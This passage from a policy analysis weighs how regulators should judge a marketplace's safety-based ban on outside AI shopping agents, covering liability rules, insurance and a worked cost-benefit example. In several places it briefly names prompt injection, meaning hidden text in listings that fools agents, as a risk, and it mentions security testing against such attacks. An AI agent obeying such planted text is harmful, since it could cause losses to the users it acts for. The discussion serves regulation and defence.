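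A second approach divides the loss according to how much control each party had. An industry report described in BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules* proposes building on the law of principal and agent, where the questions are what authority the user gave and whether the agent stayed within it. Courts could also ask who was able to prevent the harm. The marketplace could have removed the hidden text, the maker could have filtered it, and the user could have read the approval screen. This approach fits California's statute, which lets defendants point to other people's fault, and the Ninth Circuit's hint that it might treat an AI company differently if the company had more control over its agent.

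Dividing the loss this way is fair, but it would be impractical in a $90 dispute with a customer, because experts would cost far more than $90 and the companies hold nearly all the records. It works much better between companies, after one of them has refunded the customer. The PSD2 arrangement does this for bank payments, and something similar could work for agents if identified agents kept records of their users' instructions.

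Insurance helps when the responsible company has no money. A shop could ask agent makers to carry it, as PSD2 requires of payment companies, or to post a bond, a sum set aside to cover claims. Suppose an agent places 100,000 orders a year and one in 200 leads to a $90 loss. Losses would total $45,000 a year, which even a start-up could probably insure.

Leaks and attacks that hit many users at once are harder to insure. Hidden text that fools one copy of an agent will often fool the others, so thousands of claims could arrive in the same week. Insurers also have little experience with such losses, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. Bonds could also limit competition, because a shop that sets the amount can make it high enough to exclude everyone except Meta and Google. A regulator would have to set the amount,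 or at least hear complaints about it, and someone other than the shop should decide when the bond pays out.

Lawmakers could also shield platforms from liability if they require them to admit agents. US health privacy rules offer a precedent. Patients can tell a hospital to send their records to an app of their choice, and the health department says the hospital is generally not liable under those rules for what the app then does with them. The hospital can't withhold the records because the app might be careless.

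A complete liability shield for shops would be a mistake, because a marketplace that never pays for the harm caused by injected text in its listings has less reason to look for that text. The shield should cover what an outside agent does with access that the law requires, and leave the platform responsible for its own pages and security and for any warning it ignores. It should probably also protect merchants from chargebacks caused by an agent's error, because those are the losses they bear. Someone else must then refund the customer, so the shield only makes sense alongside a rule that makes the agent's maker or its insurer pay.

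### How the liability rule changes the safety claim

Whether a platform can reasonably cite liability therefore depends on a rule that lawmakers can change. If the law made a shop pay for every mistake by every agent it admitted, blocking them would be prudent even for a shop with no agent of its own. It would be inconsistent to order that shop to admit agents and still make it pay for their mistakes. Apple's complaint that companies get access without being responsible for accidents is strongest under a law like that.

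If the agent's maker carries insurance and the shop is shielded from liability, the shop can no longer cite the cost of fraud as a reason to block the agent. Its other claims also become easier to judge. A shop that expects to pay for fraud has an honest financial reason to be cautious, which outsiders can easily mistake for a wish to keep rivals out. Once someone else pays, the shop must justify a continued block by harm to users, harm to others, or its own commercial interests. A shop that kept blocking insured agents while selling its own would need to explain why.

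The liability shield doesn't protect the user's sister. Compensation reaches her late, if at all, and she never agreed to the risk in return for a convenient reorder. A platform can still cite harm to people like her even if its arguments about its own costs fail. But that harm calls for a limit on what agents can see, and the limit should apply to the platform's own agent too. For an order of dishwasher tablets, the marketplace could show any agent only the delivery address it needs.

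## The tests applied to a worked example

In this hypothetical example, an online marketplace has let outside shopping agents operate on its site for two years. It then launches its own shopping agent and, a week later, bans all the others, saying it wants to protect customers from fraud and account theft. A regulator must decide whether to allow the ban. A real case would have to start from the platform's own records rather than the facts and numbers assumed here.

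### What to demand, and in what order

The regulator should first get the marketplace's reason in writing, with a date and a description of who suffers the harm. Reasons can change during a dispute, as Google's did over Android Auto, and a dated statement makes any change easy to see. The regulator can then work through five steps.

| Step | Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the risk real? | Incident logs: fraud reports, refunds and account thefts, with the number of sessions, split between outside agents, the marketplace's own agent and customers ordering by hand |
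| 2 | Does the ban reduce it? | The same logs before and after the ban, with an estimate of how many agents evade it |
| 3 | Does the marketplace's own agent pose the same risk? | The security file on that agent: test results, known weaknesses and the approval to launch |
| 4 | Would a milder measure be enough? | The milder measures that staff considered, what each would have cost and why they rejected it |
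| 5 | Is safety why the marketplace acted? | Internal messages about the decision, and the dates on which the marketplace planned, approved and launched its own agent |

Four of these steps test the four claims behind any safety ground, and step 3 adds the equal-treatment test. Taking the steps in this sequence lets the regulator stop early. If the logs show that agents' orders go wrong no more often than orders placed by hand, the marketplace has no fraud problem to solve, and the regulator doesn't need to read its messages. Messages come last because they take longest to collect and matter most where the figures are inconclusive, but the regulator should require the marketplace to preserve them from the first day.

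The launch date is public, so it is easy to check. The date when planning began is more useful evidence, because a company could ban rival agents six months before its own is ready and then point out that it had nothing to sell at the time.

The security file may be the most useful document on the list. It might show that engineers attacked the marketplace's own agent with hidden instructions in listings, found that some worked, and approved the launch once the agent had a payment confirmation screen. The marketplace would then have to explain why the same screen isn't enough for other agents. If the file contains no such tests, the marketplace's claim that it was worried about prompt injection would be hard to believe.

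The European Commission can already demand most of this from gatekeepers. The DMA (European Union, 2022) lets it require data, algorithms and information about testing, inspect a company's premises, ask staff to explain documents, and order a gatekeeper to keep relevant records. Misleading answers can bring a fine of up to 1% of the company's worldwide turnover. The Commission may bring outside experts to an inspection, and they could examine fraud logs that a rival shouldn't see. It would more likely use ordinary competition law against a marketplace's ban on agents, but its powers there are similar.

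Under Britain's regime for the largest technology companies, a company subject to a competition requirement must also appoint a senior manager to oversee its compliance reports, according to the CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance*. The CMA can make that manager sign a declaration that a report is complete and accurate, and can fine the manager personally for failing to prevent a breach of the reporting rules. A similar signed declaration would make incident logs more believable.

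### The ordinary losses

Suppose the logs show 1 million outside-agent sessions a year and an average loss of €150 per incident, whoever pays it. The milder alternative to a ban is to require agents to identify themselves and customers to confirm each payment. Some agents evade the ban, so it doesn't eliminate incidents.

| | Incidents per 100,000 sessions | Incidents a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
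| Open access | 20 | 200 | €30,000 |
| Identification plus payment confirmation | 4 | 40 | €6,000 |
| Ban | 2 | 20 | €3,000 |

The ban also deprives customers of outside agents, which save them time and sometimes find cheaper products. In the example, this benefit is worth €0.40 per session, after allowing for customers who switch to the marketplace's own agent. Over a million sessions, the ban therefore costs users €400,000 and saves €3,000 more than the milder measure.

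The €0.40 is the least certain number here, since a regulator would have to estimate it from surveys or from what people pay for agents. But it would have to be below a third of a cent for the ban to have a net benefit. Allowing for evasion doesn't help the case for the ban much, because users still lose €360,000 if a tenth of the sessions continue despite it.

The milder measure, a confirmation screen, saves €24,000 a year compared with open access, or 2.4 cents per session. If the average annoyance to customers outweighs that saving, these figures favour leaving the screen out.

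### Adding a rare breach

The ordinary losses don't include the event that security teams fear most, a break-in at an agent maker that holds many customers' logins. Suppose such a breach would cost €5 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year under the milder measure and a 1% chance under the ban. On average, the breach would cost €500,000 a year under the milder measure and €50,000 under the ban.

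| Average yearly cost | Milder measure | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incidents | €6,000 | €3,000 |
| Mass breach | €500,000 | €50,000 |
| Value that users lose | none | €400,000 |
| Total | €506,000 | €453,000 |

With this one assumption about an event that has never happened at this marketplace, the ban saves a further €450,000 and becomes the better choice by €53,000 a year.

That lead is fragile. The ban wins only if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by at least 7.94 percentage points, so it would lose if the chance under the milder measure were 8% instead of 10%. It would also lose if the marketplace's own agent could be breached and customers moving to that agent raised the chance under the ban from 1% to 3%, so the security file bears on the size of the risk as well as on fairness. The ban would lose too if requiring agents to use limited tokens instead of passwords cut the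 cost of a breach to €4 million.

Averages can also mislead. If a €5 million loss is spread evenly over 50,000 customers, the average is a fair measure, because each loses €100 and can be refunded. It is a poor measure if a few hundred people lose their savings, or if the leak reveals the address of somebody hiding from a violent partner. A regulator who counted the breach at twice its cash cost for reasons like these would find the ban better by about €500,000.

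### What evidence about a rare event looks like

The marketplace's history can't settle the matter. If the chance of a breach were 10% a year, there would still be an 81% chance of two years without one and a 35% chance of ten. The chance would fall below 5% only after 29 years. Watching 29 agent makers for one year would give the same information, but only if their risks were similar and independent. Many of them rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers, so their risks may not be independent.

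The regulator could get better evidence from several sources. Companies that collect bank data for financial apps have held other people's logins for years, and their record of breaches gives a starting estimate. An audit of each agent's maker can establish whether it stores passwords or limited tokens, how many accounts one break-in would expose, and how quickly the marketplace could cancel the access. Hired testers can also try to break in. This evidence could show whether the probability is closer to 10% or 2%. It wouldn't give an exact figure, but the regulator doesn't need one here.

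The marketplace should also have to explain how the ban lowers the chance to 1%. If a customer's password stays on an agent maker's server after the ban, a thief can still steal it and sign in to the marketplace by hand. The ban works against this risk only if makers delete the logins they hold or customers change their passwords, so the regulator should ask whether the marketplace told makers or customers to do so.

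### Who should have to prove what

Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must "ensure and demonstrate" that it complies, so missing evidence counts against the gatekeeper. In April 2025 the Commission ruled against Apple's restrictions on developers telling customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store. The Commission found that Apple had "failed to demonstrate" that these restrictions were objectively necessary and proportionate, the Cyprus News Agency reported.

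For ordinary incidents, this rule is fair because the marketplace holds all the logs. For the breach, it would be too harsh if "demonstrate" meant proving a 10% chance from past cases, because a platform could then ban agents only after a disaster. The marketplace should instead have to describe how a breach would happen, give a range for its likelihood and cost, say where the range comes from, and explain why the milder measure would reduce the danger less than the ban would.

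The marketplace can't see how another company stores passwords, and it shouldn't lose for lack of that evidence. The agent's maker has the evidence and should have to produce an audit. If Meta provided one and a start-up refused, the marketplace could exclude the start-up but would have to admit Meta. A ban on every agent would survive only if the marketplace had asked for audits and none of the makers could pass one. Splitting the burden this way also discourages bluffing, because a maker that denies the danger has to open its systems to an auditor, and a platform that claims the danger is serious has to say what would satisfy it.

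The estimates will soon be out of date, so a ruling based on a guess about breaches needs a clause that allows it to be reopened. Under a similar clause in the DMA, the Commission can reopen a specification decision if the facts change materially or if it received incomplete or misleading information.

### If the marketplace had no agent of its own

If the marketplace has no product of its own to protect, its safety reason is easier to believe, and the regulator cannot use the security file or the launch date as evidence. The regulator should instead ask for any plans for a future agent, advertising forecasts that mention agents, the rules for other automated tools such as price trackers, and contracts with agent makers, which could show that the marketplace has sold one of them exclusive access.

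The ban also costs customers more, because those who would have switched to the marketplace's own agent now have to order by hand. If the loss rises from €0.40 to €0.50 per session, the ban's total becomes €553,000, and the milder measure again costs less, even with the breach included. The marketplace with the more believable reason would then have the weaker case on cost.

The sum counts what customers lose this year but leaves out the harm to competition, such as higher prices or a worse agent once customers have only one to choose from. A marketplace that sells its own agent causes more of that harm, and competition authorities exist mainly to prevent it. The sum therefore doesn't show that a marketplace should launch its own agent to justify a ban. A regulator who can't put a number on the harm to competition should at least not treat a €53,000 lead as decisive.

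The law is also less strict with a platform that has no agent of its own. The DMA's interoperability duty covers only functions that the gatekeeper's own products have or use. Under ordinary competition law, an authority would have to explain which market the ban distorts when the platform doesn't compete in agents.

### If the platform were small

Suppose a shop for second-hand musical instruments gets 20,000 agent sessions a year, a fiftieth of the marketplace's number. Its ban costs users €8,000. Ordinary losses would be €600 with open access, €120 with the milder measure and €60 under the ban. If the cost of a breach is also fifty times smaller, at €100,000, the ban still comes out ahead by about €1,000.

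The cost of running a certification scheme doesn't shrink in the same way. If writing tests, running them and hearing appeals costs €100,000 a year, no benefit in this example comes close to covering that. According to an outline published by Japanese Law Translation, the test in Japan's smartphone law is whether a milder measure would be "too difficult". That wording would suit the instrument shop because it allows for what a company can afford.

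The shop could still accept certificates from other issuers. EPICENTER proposes something similar for phones, where every app would get ordinary access but only products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act would get deep access to the system. Such a certificate would be better evidence of how securely a company built its product than of whether an agent obeys hidden text in a listing. Certification for Android would be closer to what the shop needs, but it won't start until May 2027 and could disappear if Google's court challenge succeeds. For now, the shop could rely on the card networks' vetting and let its payment provider show the confirmation screen.

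A regulator should mostly leave the shop alone, because nobody will designate it as a gatekeeper and its customers can buy a guitar elsewhere. It would still be reasonable to expect the shop to publish a short explanation of the risk and of which certificate would persuade it to lift the block.

### The answer while evidence is missing

Audits and logs take months, and the regulator has to decide what to allow in the meantime. Wolters Kluwer reports that in the Italian WhatsApp case, the competition authority justified acting early by citing "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models and the exponential growth of AI assistants. The wait can also be long, since antitrust investigations have no legal deadline, according to the European Commission.

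The example gives the regulator a rough way to choose even if it can't tell whether the marketplace's breach figures are right or whether the milder measure would keep the chance at 1%, as the ban does. If the marketplace is right, admitting agents for a year costs €53,000 more than banning them. If it is wrong, the ban costs €397,000 more than admitting them. The ban therefore has the lower expected cost only if the regulator is more than about 88% sure that the marketplace is right, and that much confidence is hard to justify when the company has shown no evidence.

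For now, the marketplace should therefore readmit outside agents under the milder measure, with limited tokens replacing stored passwords to reduce the damage from a breach. This mostly restores an arrangement that worked for two years, so it requires little new engineering. The marketplace should keep the power to suspend a single agent immediately if it sees harm, provided it sends the regulator its evidence the same day.

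Six months would be long enough to learn much about whether the milder measure works. About 500,000 sessions would produce around 20 incidents if it works as well as the example assumes, and around 100 if it does nothing. The breach won't show up in that count, so the audits and the marketplace's own account of the danger should be due within the same six months. The agents should keep their access if the marketplace submits nothing, but any agent whose maker submits no audit should lose it.

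The marketplace should publish each agent's incident rate every month. Wolters Kluwer borrows a distinction from the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz between "police patrol" oversight, where officials look for trouble themselves, and "fire alarm" oversight, where outsiders with access to information raise complaints. Published rates would allow fire alarm oversight, which takes less work for a regulator with few engineers.

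A ban is sometimes the better interim measure. If an attack is under way, the marketplace should be able to shut out every agent for, say, two weeks while it finds the cause. A ban is also easier to justify when the harm is hard to undo. If the regulator counts the breach at twice its cash cost for that reason, it needs to be only about 44% sure of the marketplace's figures to prefer a ban. Harm from an agent that reads other people's private messages should probably count for even more, so a messaging platform could reasonably keep such agents out until they pass a test, as long as its own agent has to pass the same test first.
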